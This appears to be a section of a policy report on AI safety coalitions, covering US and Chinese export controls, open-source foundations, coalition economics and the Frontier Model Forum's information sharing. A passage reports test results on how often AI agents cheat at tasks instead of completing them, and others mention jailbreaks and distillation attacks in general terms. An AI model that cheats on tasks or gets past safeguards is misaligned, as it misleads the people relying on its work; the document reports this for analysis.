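Another rule would extend the list's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. The Bureau issued it in September 2025 but has suspended it until 10 January 2027, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended limits on rare-earth exports (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). The existing restrictions on listed companies remain in force during the suspension (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027*, 2026). If the suspension ends, a coalition will have to check who owns each Chinese member.

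### China's controls on technology and staff

A Chinese lab needs to check its own country's rules before it shares anything. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers controlled technology that leaves the country or that Chinese citizens or companies provide to foreigners. Like the American rule on deemed exports, it can apply to a conversation between two people in the same building.

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. In August 2020 it added some AI technologies to the restricted group, including speech recognition and systems that recommend content to individual users. To export restricted technology, a company needs preliminary approval from the authorities before it starts serious negotiations with a foreign partner, and a licence after it signs the contract. A Chinese developer might therefore need approval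 before it can seriously negotiate a coalition with foreign firms.

Some controls also restrict people's work directly. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce prohibited Chinese citizens from giving substantial help to rare-earth mining and processing abroad without permission. It exempted technology already in the public domain or used in basic scientific research. The rules did not concern AI, and China suspended them a month later under the trade truce. But they show that the government is willing to restrict its experts' work for foreign organisations, and it could do the same to AI researchers.

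China also keeps lists of foreign companies. In April 2025 it banned exports to 16 American entities of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It has suspended that ban for two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). A coalition with American and Chinese members could lose some of them at short notice if either government lists them.

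### What could a US lab share with a Chinese lab at the end of 2026?

National-security restrictions on a Chinese lab depend on whether the material is public, how much computing power the work needs, and whether the lab is on the Entity List.

| What the US lab does | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Publishes a safety test with its code, then discusses the published work with Chinese researchers | Permitted, even if they work for a listed company |
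| Trains a model jointly with a Chinese lab on 1,000 H100 chips in Singapore | Licensable, with the Bureau deciding case by case |
| Sends unpublished training code to Zhipu | Barred without a licence, and the Bureau normally refuses one |

In the Singapore example, the chip supplier or the data centre needs the licence. The Bureau considers it a warning sign of a violation if a foreign data centre cannot provide enough information about its customers, so the US lab would probably have to disclose a good deal about the project.

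Much of what a safety coalition would want to share falls between these examples. A US lab could probably send an ordinary unpublished test result to an unlisted Chinese lab without a licence, after checking that the result contains no controlled technology and that the recipient won't use it for a prohibited military purpose. The US-China AI dialogue is between governments and does not exempt companies from any of these rules.

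### Can a coalition move out of reach?

RISC-V is a free set of basic instructions for processors, which any company can use to design its own chips. The foundation that maintains it was incorporated in the United States and had both American and Chinese members. It decided in 2019 to move to Switzerland and completed the move in 2020. Its chief executive at the time, Calista Redmond, said US restrictions had not affected its work, but members abroad would feel more comfortable if it were based elsewhere.

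RISC-V's move to Switzerland reassured members but changed little in law. Its specifications are public, so export rules already did not apply to them. American members are still subject to US law, and US export controls apply to secret US technology wherever a coalition is based. A safety coalition could move to Geneva to look more neutral, but it would still need licences to share controlled research.

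Sanctions can restrict who takes part even in a project that publishes everything. In October 2024 the project that develops the Linux kernel, the core of the open-source operating system, removed about a dozen people with links to Russia from its list of maintainers, who review and approve changes to parts of the code. The first announcement mentioned only "various compliance requirements". James Bottomley, a senior developer, later explained that the project could not keep maintainers whose employers were under US sanctions.

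Those sanctions restrict dealings with the companies themselves, even when the technology is public. The Russian developers could still download, copy and change Linux, but they lost their formal role in running the project. Similarly, a sanctioned AI lab could read everything a safety coalition published but might be unable to sit on its committees. Public work is easier for firms that are only on the Entity List. Huawei, for example, belongs to a US-based open-source AI foundation.

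### Security and rival alliances

The Bureau argues for restricting computing power on the grounds that China could use it to train AI models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The argument is strong for chips, because two users cannot run the same chip at full power at once, and a supplier can stop providing access. Shared research differs because a partner cannot be made to forget a method it has learned, which is a reason for caution before sharing. But the method may also prevent an accident in the partner's laboratory, a benefit the Bureau does not address in its argument about computing power.

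Exclusion can also lead the excluded firms to work together. Suppose three of the five firms in the know-how model are domestic and two are foreign, with A = 20 and identical products as before.

| Alliances | Profit of each domestic firm | Profit of each foreign firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | 17.36 | 17.36 | 217.0 |
| Three domestic firms, foreign firms separate | 20.25 | 6.25 | 171.1 |
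| Three domestic firms, two foreign firms | 17.36 | 10.03 | 177.3 |

Barring the foreign firms from the coalition raises the domestic firms' profits only until the foreign firms form their own alliance. After that, the domestic firms earn the same as they would have with everyone in one coalition, and buyers are worse off. A government concerned about security might still prefer this outcome because each foreign firm can use only two units of know-how instead of five, although each domestic firm then has only three.

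There is some historical evidence that exclusion leads to rival alliances. In 1996 ten Japanese chipmakers founded their own research consortium, Selete, but Japan had organised national chip research since the 1970s and they might have done so even if Sematech had admitted NEC. After the Linux maintainers were removed, Russia's digital ministry announced plans for a separate Linux community, but maintaining an operating system is much harder than announcing a community.

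Excluding foreign partners can also fail to achieve its purpose. Sematech tried to build a supply chain from American firms alone and invested $75 million in GCA, a maker of chip-printing machines, which closed anyway. CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* concludes that American chipmakers need trusted foreign partners. It refers to partners in Europe and Japan, though, so its conclusion is more useful for choosing among allies than for deciding whether to admit a Chinese firm.

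## Why do open-source foundations hold competing firms together?

Any company can use Linux without joining or paying the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports its development. Yet more than 1,000 organisations are members, including direct competitors in chips and cloud computing. In the public-good game, by contrast, no more than three firms keep cooperating once everyone can use the results. Foundations attract more because their members pay mainly for things other than the code.

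### How a foundation works

Companies may hesitate to rely on an open-source project owned by a rival, because the owner could later change the terms or favour its own products. A foundation reduces that risk by taking over the project's name and other shared assets. According to a Linux Foundation statement in The Stack, the foundation holds the trademarks and no single member can steer a project.

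The licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, and nobody can withdraw it from versions already released. Developers who dislike a project's direction can therefore fork it, which means copying the code and developing it separately. They usually can't take the name, so ownership of the trademark matters.

Some licences also require sharing. A company that distributes a modified version of Linux must make its changes available to the people who receive it. The licences for Kubernetes and PyTorch, both discussed below, do not require this.

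Foundations usually separate funding from technical decisions. Companies pay dues according to their membership tier, and the top tier comes with a seat on the board that sets the budget. Maintainers decide which code to accept, and developers usually become maintainers by contributing good work over time. A company can still gain technical influence by employing maintainers.

In the know-how model, open code corresponds to full leakage (s = 1). An outside firm learns nothing extra by joining, so the members have no reason to refuse it. But the firm also has no reason to join unless membership brings something else, such as a say in the project's direction or early knowledge of its plans.

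Companies also benefit from contributing code, whether or not they pay dues. A company that keeps its changes private has to refit them to each new version. If the maintainers accept the changes, the rest of the project has to stay compatible with them.

### Linux, Kubernetes and PyTorch

Linus Torvalds released the first version of Linux in 1991. About 15,600 developers from more than 1,400 companies contributed to the kernel between 2005 and 2017, according to the Linux Foundation's 2017 report. In the latest period the report covers, Intel's staff made 13.1% of the changes and unpaid developers made 8.2%.

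Much of this work makes a company's own hardware run properly on Linux, which is of little use to its competitors. Huawei made more changes to Linux 5.10, released in December 2020, than any other company, according to the Linux news site LWN. Huawei was already on the US Entity List, but the export rules don't cover published code.

Customers can draw a reluctant rival into a foundation, as happened with Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many computers. Google released it in 2014 and gave it to the new Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, in 2015. Amazon led the cloud market and had a competing product. It joined the CNCF in August 2017, after a CNCF survey found that 63% of Kubernetes workloads were already running on Amazon's cloud. Staying out would have made Amazon's service less attractive to those customers, and everyone else could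 still have used Kubernetes. The CNCF had nearly 800 members by February 2026 (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*).

Google handled Istio, a related project, differently. In 2020 it gave the trademark to a new organisation it had helped set up. IBM, a co-founder of Istio, objected publicly because it had expected the project to go to the CNCF. Google transferred it there in 2022.

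In September 2022, Meta transferred PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, to a new foundation, sharing the board with AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2024) found that Meta then contributed less while outside companies contributed more. Neutral ownership attracted more contributions from firms that sell complementary products, such as chips, but not from firms that mainly used PyTorch.

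### When sponsors leave or contributors split off

OpenStack, a set of programs for running a private cloud, shows the limits of this arrangement. Rackspace and NASA started it in 2010, and its foundation opened in 2012 with eight top-tier sponsors. One of them, Nebula, closed in 2015. Hewlett Packard Enterprise sold its OpenStack business to another sponsor, SUSE, in 2017, and SUSE stopped selling its own OpenStack product in 2019.

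These companies had hoped to sell products based on OpenStack, and they lost interest when those products sold poorly, despite the foundation's neutral governance. The software remained in use, however. By 2022 it was running on more than 40 million processor cores, according to the foundation's user survey, so a project can lose sponsors without losing users.

Redis, a popular database, split because of a dispute over who should profit from it. In March 2024 the company that owned the name changed the licence so that cloud providers could no longer freely sell the database as a service. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

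By LWN's count, the company had made only about a fifth of the recent changes, while one developer at Tencent had made about a quarter. Outside contributors could therefore continue development without the company. A firm that leaves a research club loses access to later results, but here the departing firms took all the existing code and many of the people who wrote it. The company began offering an open-source licence again in 2025.

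### The Agentic AI Foundation

Leading AI developers now have a foundation of this kind for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with other software. The Linux Foundation launched it on 9 December 2025. In its announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed three founding projects:

- Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, is a standard way to connect models to tools and data.
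- goose, from the payments company Block, is a program for building and running agents.
- AGENTS.md, from OpenAI, is a standard file that tells coding agents how to work on a particular project.

A common protocol saves much duplicated work. If five developers each connected to 1,000 tools in their own way, the tools might need 5,000 connectors. With one protocol, each tool needs one connector and each developer supports one standard, for a total of 1,005 pieces of work.

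Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined as the eight Platinum members, the top tier. Another 18 companies joined as Gold members and 23 as Silver. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 more members, including the Chinese companies Huawei and Lenovo as Gold members and the French AI developer Mistral as a Silver member. Membership reached 247 in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), and 305 in October, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

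| Date | Members | Some of the organisations that joined |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | 49 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft |
| 24 February 2026 | 146 | Huawei, Lenovo, Mistral |
| 18 May 2026 | 190 | Universities and national laboratories |
| 13 August 2026 | 247 | Alibaba, Visa |
| 22 October 2026 | 305 | Ant Group, Dell, SoftBank |

These totals overstate how many rivals are cooperating. Many members, such as banks and payment companies, want to use agents and do not compete with the AI developers. The last three announcements also include 51 Associate members, which are nonprofits, universities and public bodies that pay nothing. The announced arrivals add up to 304, so hardly any members seem to have left. But even the founders had belonged for less than a year, so few members would have had to decide yet whether to renew.

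The Agentic AI Foundation charges Platinum members $350,000 and Gold members $200,000, while Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000 depending on their size. Companies new to the Linux Foundation pay up to $20,000 more. Each Platinum member gets a board seat, while Gold members elect someone to a seat they share. At these prices, the 50 Gold members announced so far pay $10 million in total and the eight Platinum members pay $2.8 million.

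The founders took every Platinum place, so Huawei and Alibaba could not have bought a board seat of their own. Membership is therefore open in the lower tiers but closed at the top. The Platinum members have considerable power over which projects enter the foundation. According to Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon, a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals.

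There is little sign that the eight have used this power against rivals, though they could. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that it had ten projects by October, and that the four newest came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba. Even a project that the committee rejected would stay free for anyone to use.

Paying for a seat doesn't give a firm control of MCP itself. According to the project's own announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the board would handle budgets, recruitment and the approval of projects, while each project kept control of its technical direction. MCP's existing maintainers would continue to make the technical decisions. Since they include Anthropic employees, Anthropic could give up ownership while keeping most of its technical influence.

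ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot already supported MCP before Anthropic gave it away, so neutral ownership may matter less for whether rivals adopt the protocol than for whether they keep investing in it. Nalley credits the move to neutral ownership with making possible MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show charts and forms inside a chat. OpenAI and Anthropic developed the extension together and released it in January 2026, but that was only seven weeks after the foundation opened, and it built on earlier work.

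### Who contributes when everyone can use the result?

The number of paying members is a poor measure of how many do the work. Dedeurwaerdere, Melindi-Ghidi and Sas (2017), in *Networked Innovation and Coalition Formation*, model a group of developers who produce knowledge that anyone can use. Each decides whether to contribute one unit at a cost of c, and every unit gives each developer a benefit of b, whether or not they contributed.

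Contributors also get private benefits, such as learning and visibility, worth αb. Those who belong to the group value the sense of belonging at β, and their colleagues' approval is worth (1 − α)bθ, where θ measures how much they care about it. Approval falls as α rises because a contributor who gains a lot personally seems less public-spirited. With k members, the payoffs are

member: kb − c + αb + β + (1 − α)bθ

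outsider: kb

The model assumes that contributing alone doesn't pay. Members start to break even when their number reaches

k = c/b − α − β/b − (1 − α)θ

This number, rounded up to a whole number, is normally also the stable size. If one member left a group of that size, the others would stop contributing and the leaver would get nothing. In a larger group, a member could leave and keep most of the benefit. This has the same effect as a minimum participation rule, but here the threat to stop is believable because the remaining members would lose by continuing.

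The table uses 20 developers with b = 1 and c = 10. Its first column adds up everything that only contributing members receive.

| Members-only benefits | Stable number of members | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 7.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 19.5 | – |

Raising the reward for contributors shrinks the group at first, because fewer members are needed to break even. Once the reward plus a contributor's own share of the public benefit covers the cost of contributing, everyone joins. Modest rewards may therefore fail to bring a foundation wide participation.

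Raising private benefits alone can have the opposite effect. If θ is above 1, contributors lose more in approval than they gain privately, so the group has to be larger to compensate. Dedeurwaerdere and colleagues note that this fits a 2003 survey in which programmers hoping to advance their careers were more common in large projects. The match is suggestive, but the survey did not measure θ, and companies probably care less than individuals about belonging and approval.

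Groups too small to succeed separately can also succeed together. Suppose four developers would contribute only in a group of at least six, and four others only in a group of at least five. Neither set of four can start alone, but six of the eight can form a stable group. This may help explain why foundations recruit companies with different reasons for taking part.

Companies free-ride on open code, sometimes at considerable risk to themselves. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw in OpenSSL, which much of the internet used for encryption. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies promised $100,000 a year each, through the Linux Foundation, to support OpenSSL and similar projects. They could have afforded this earlier, but each could use the software without paying. When the Agentic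 AI Foundation launched, The Stack reported that other open-source foundations were in financial difficulty as corporate sponsorship declined.

### Why frontier research is different

A company is more willing to give away a small improvement than one that would put it ahead. Suppose one of the five firms in the know-how model finds a way to lower its unit cost. With A = 20 and identical products, every firm earns 11.11 beforehand. The firm that made the improvement then earns the following:

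| Fall in unit cost | Profit if the firm keeps it secret | Profit if every firm gets it | Value of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.67 | 11.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 14.06 | 11.67 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 44.44 | 16.00 | 28.44 |

If maintaining a private version costs 1, the firm releases any improvement smaller than about 0.22 and keeps anything larger. The same company can therefore contribute generously to a foundation and still be secretive about its main product. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, gave the foundation connecting tools but kept their most capable models closed.

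A company gains less from keeping a technology secret when rivals could easily build something similar, as is probably the case with tools like MCP. It may also gain by giving away something that helps sell its main product. More tools that work with MCP make Claude more useful, even though they also help ChatGPT. Some AI developers, including Alibaba, go further and publish the weights of many of their models, so what firms share and what they keep secret depends partly on how they make money.

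A shared standard also needs little enforcement, because a developer that dropped MCP would have to persuade thousands of tool makers to support something else. Research sharing is harder to maintain, since a firm that stops sharing keeps everything it has already learned and no longer helps its competitors. An agreement to develop new models more slowly is harder still, because a firm that breaks it can move ahead of those that comply.

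Firms have more reason to share some kinds of safety research than others. A common format for reporting test results, like MCP, becomes more useful as more developers adopt it. A new training method that makes a model more reliable could win customers, so the firm that discovers it has more to lose by sharing.

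## Does publishing safety research weaken the reason to join?

An AI developer can read a published safety method for free without joining the coalition that produced it. Open-source foundations still attract members because those members pay mainly for things other than access to the software. A coalition that offers mainly research findings gives developers less reason to join, and each finding it publishes weakens that reason further.

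A simple condition illustrates the problem. A firm joins if

(1 − p)V > C + L

V is the value to the firm of everything the other members find, and p is the share of that value that comes from findings they publish. C is the cost of membership, including staff time and legal work. L is what the firm loses by disclosing to competitors work it would otherwise have kept secret.

Suppose V is 100, C is 10 and L is 25.

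| Published share p | Value that only members get | Cost of joining, C + L | Does the firm join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60 | 35 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 20 | 35 | No |

The firm joins only if p, the share of findings the coalition publishes, is below 0.65. A coalition that publishes 80% could recruit the firm by cutting the share to 60%. The firm would then get 65 inside, after its costs, or 60 outside. It would join, but it would be worse off than before the cut, when it got 80 outside. Any firm that stayed outside would lose 20. The members would gain whatever the newcomer knows, but they might face more danger from outsiders that now know less.

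Members could instead see the findings early and publish them all later. If a finding stays useful for two years and its value is spread evenly over that time, a six-month lead is worth 25, which is too little to make this firm join. The firm would need a lead of about eight and a half months. A warning about an attack loses most of its value within days, so even a short lead on one could be enough.

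### When does a developer gain by publishing?

A developer may want its rivals to use its safety methods, because an accident at one company could bring new restrictions or lost customers for all of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, days after its release, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. The department may have been reacting to each model's capabilities, but a developer can't count on being judged separately from its competitors. In September, as public fear of AI grew, OpenAI said it was working with rivals on a common standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

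Suppose an accident at any of five labs would cost every lab 1,000, and a new method lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point at each lab that uses it. A lab that keeps the method secret gains 10. If it publishes and the other four adopt the method, it gains 50. It should therefore publish a finished method unless its rivals, once safer, would take more than 40 of its profit.

Whether the labs still need a coalition depends on what the research costs. If lost sales are negligible and the method costs 30, a lab would gain by developing it alone and giving it away, though it would prefer that another lab paid. If the method costs 60, no lab would pay for it alone, even though the five together would gain 250. They would then need to share the cost but could still publish the result.

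Publishing also lets outside researchers check the work and find mistakes, and it probably makes a lab more attractive to researchers who want credit for what they do. A private exchange does less of both. When these benefits and the gain from safer rivals exceed the cost of the research and the lost sales, a lab has reason to do the work and publish it without any coalition.

However, rivals may not use what they read. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the company Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheat instead of completing a task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a rate of 8.0% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon. Google's researchers presumably had access to much the same knowledge for both models, so the difference between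 them more likely comes from their age or size, or from how much effort went into reducing cheating. Joining a coalition would not necessarily change any of these.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also reports that safeguards differ widely between developers, and proposes a minimum standard that includes only defences some developers already use.

### How much do the labs publish?

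The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, counts each lab's technical safety publications relevant to extreme risks. It leaves out work on hallucinations and the reports that accompany new models.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
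| Meta | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three labs account for 38 of the 41 publications in 2025. The labs together published 24 in the first five months of 2026, a rate of about 58 a year, so the count is no evidence that they are becoming more secretive. However, the institute took over the list from an independent researcher in mid-2025, and the two may have searched differently.

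Some of the zeros are also misleading, because DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai publish model weights, which let outside researchers study the models directly. DeepSeek has also released versions saved partway through training. Other labs can use the weights and these earlier versions for their own safety research.

The condition depends on the share of useful findings that labs publish, which a count of papers doesn't measure. A lab that has published 20 papers might have kept five useful findings secret, or 50. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post based on several accounts from people with knowledge of the labs, states with confidence that labs keep some safety research internal. It is much more tentative about the reasons, and allows that harmless ones may fully explain the secrecy.

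### What do they hold back?

The labs' practice follows a rough division:

| Labs often publish | Labs often withhold or share privately |
|---|---|
| Methods for training and monitoring models | Live threats, such as signs that a particular group is attacking a model |
| Evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | Working jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards |
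| Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally | Vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet |
| General descriptions of dangerous capabilities | Details that would help someone use those capabilities |

A single project can include both published and private work. Gray Swan publishes its results and methods but keeps the test questions private so that developers don't train their models on them. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published a way of rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. The forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the score reflects how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to find and use. Anyone can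 use the ratings or comment on them, but a company can rate a jailbreak without publishing it.

Like other shared standards, the ratings are worth giving away. Publishing a working jailbreak, however, helps attackers as well as other developers.

Labs also withhold information for commercial reasons. The AI Safety Index notes that OpenAI may redact its published safety findings for security or proprietary reasons, and that Meta may remove trade secrets. A lab might show a dangerous finding to a few trusted competitors, but it would be unlikely to show them a trade secret. A coalition's members would therefore see only part of what labs keep from the public.

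### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum is a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. On 28 March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and flaws in AI models, including jailbreaks
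- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Labs would not publish most of these in full, so p in the condition is low. But the Forum also briefed members on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's public reports about misuse. From those briefings, members gained at most some extra explanation or an earlier warning.

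The terms also reduce what a member risks by sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. It also says companies share less when they fear competitive disadvantage, legal liability or penalties from regulators, and it presents the narrow scope as a way to keep them participating. But the limit may be hard to enforce, since recipients can't unlearn a method.

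Sharing is voluntary, which further lowers the cost of joining. The firm in the earlier example would join even at p = 0.8 if it planned to disclose nothing, because it would get 20 for a cost of 10. But if every member disclosed nothing, there would be nothing to receive. The agreement therefore depends on members expecting one another to contribute.

Members do seem to have contributed. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information about vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for handling prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. It planned to share some tools privately because they were too sensitive to publish.

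In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. These are its own claims. It has not said how many items each company shared or how many were new to the others, so V could be large or small.

### Sharing information about model copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by distillation. The report fits the Forum's public position. In February, the Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) had warned that a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

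This kind of information suits a closed group. Publishing the signs that identify a copier would help the copier avoid them, so p is close to zero. A company blocked by one lab may try another, so a warning is valuable to the other labs. The lab giving the warning probably reveals little about its own technology.

The labs also have a large financial interest in stopping copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites an estimate by US authorities that copying costs American labs billions of dollars a year in revenue. The true loss may be smaller, because some people who use a cheap copy would never have paid for the original. Still, the labs would have reason to cooperate against copying even if it posed no danger to the public, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they would share a safety method that helped their competitors.

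This kind of members-only information can't attract every developer. A lab that lets anyone download its best model has much less to lose from copying through outputs, so V is small for it. Members would also probably not explain their detection methods to a company they suspect of copying. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both identified DeepSeek as carrying out such attacks. If they are right, sharing these methods with DeepSeek would help it avoid detection.

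### Does members-only information attract new members?

There is little sign so far that publishing safety research weakens the reason to join. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* shows that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, ten months before the Forum announced the agreement. The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, more than 14 months after the announcement, according to its director's testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026).

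The timing doesn't settle the question. The Forum had planned since 2023 to set up a way of sharing information, so Amazon and Meta may have joined partly because they expected it. Other developers may have applied after March 2025 and been refused, or the legal risks may have put them off. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law. The agreement may also matter more for keeping existing members than for attracting new ones, since a company that left would presumably lose access.

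The Forum also gives away much of its other work. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects such as safety testing and the security of AI agents. A developer outside the Forum can follow all this guidance without paying dues or disclosing anything.

The Forum now plans to extend the private exchange itself to non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. A developer could then receive some of the information without being a member, which would weaken one reason to join. But if non-members had to share their own findings in return, they would effectively be members of the information-sharing coalition. The Forum might bring more developers into the exchange this way than by waiting for them to join.

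## Which AI developers have joined safety coalitions, and which have not?

No arrangement on AI safety includes every frontier developer. By December 2026, companies were working together in two bodies, the Frontier Model Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance. They had also signed four sets of promises that each company carries out on its own. The table uses the latest list of members or signatories for each arrangement. xAI is also called SpaceXAI, and Zhipu is also called Z.ai.

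| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes, in June | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
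| Amazon | Yes, in June | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | No | Unconfirmed | No | No |
| Xiaomi | No | No | No | Unconfirmed | No | No |

At least eleven of the thirteen developers have signed the Seoul commitments or the very similar Chinese ones. Only eight belong to either of the two joint bodies, and none of them is Chinese.

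### Joint work and parallel promises

Only the first two columns describe R&D coalitions in the economic sense. A company that promises to test its own models exchanges no knowledge with the other signatories. Its signature doesn't lower a rival's costs, so the others have no commercial reason to exclude it. This is probably one reason more companies have made such promises than have taken part in joint work.

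A company can still free-ride by taking few precautions itself while benefiting from its rivals' caution. Signatories can do this too if nobody checks their compliance.

The two joint bodies are also much narrower than the coalitions in the models, because their members share some safety and security work but keep most of their research to themselves.

### Admission to the Frontier Model Forum

When the Forum started in 2023, its four founders called on other companies to join, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Applicants have to meet three conditions, set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*:

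- Capability: the company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- Safety record: it must publicly acknowledge the risks of such models, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing them, and support outside research. Its safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release.
- Contribution: it must take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

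The capability test is less strict than it sounds, because the Frontier Model Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. In December 2026, a company therefore had to beat only the models already widely deployed by December 2025, and a developer eleven months behind the leader would normally pass. A qualifying model can be further behind the best one in capability when the field is moving faster.

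The safety conditions leave more room for judgement. Members' representatives sit on the Forum's board, so rivals probably have the final say on whether an applicant's evidence is good enough. This is exclusive membership, as defined earlier. An outsider has no seat on the board and no right to the information that members share privately.

No refusal to join or failed application has become public. The Frontier Model Forum had six members in June 2026. In November the text of its home page named only the four founders, but that alone doesn't show that Amazon and Meta had left. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, so if the three-year condition applied to them, it would run until May 2027, and their staying until then would be weak evidence that they still find membership worthwhile.

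### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 with nearly 40 companies to build open security tools for AI systems. Eight days later it had more than 120 members, including Amazon, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. In September the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation to have a neutral host, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026).

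The Open Secure AI Alliance appears to have open admission. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* invites companies, researchers and governments to join, contribute tools or research, and help shape advice to policymakers. Amazon contributed software for building AI agents and a language for limiting what they may do. Mistral released a model that detects unsafe content, and Microsoft offered several testing tools.

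Much of this is work that members did individually and shared with everyone. Outsiders miss little except a say in future work, so the Alliance is more like the open-source foundations than a research club. The clearest joint project is a proposed exchange for reports of AI incidents and near misses. It would collect reports confidentially, warn the affected organisations and publish the general lessons. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat helped draft the proposal. Outsiders would have a stronger reason to join the Alliance if they received the warnings later than members, or not at all.

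NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* does not list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta among the alliance's partners. The Stack reports that NVIDIA failed to persuade OpenAI and Anthropic to join. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* found no clear reason for the absence of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

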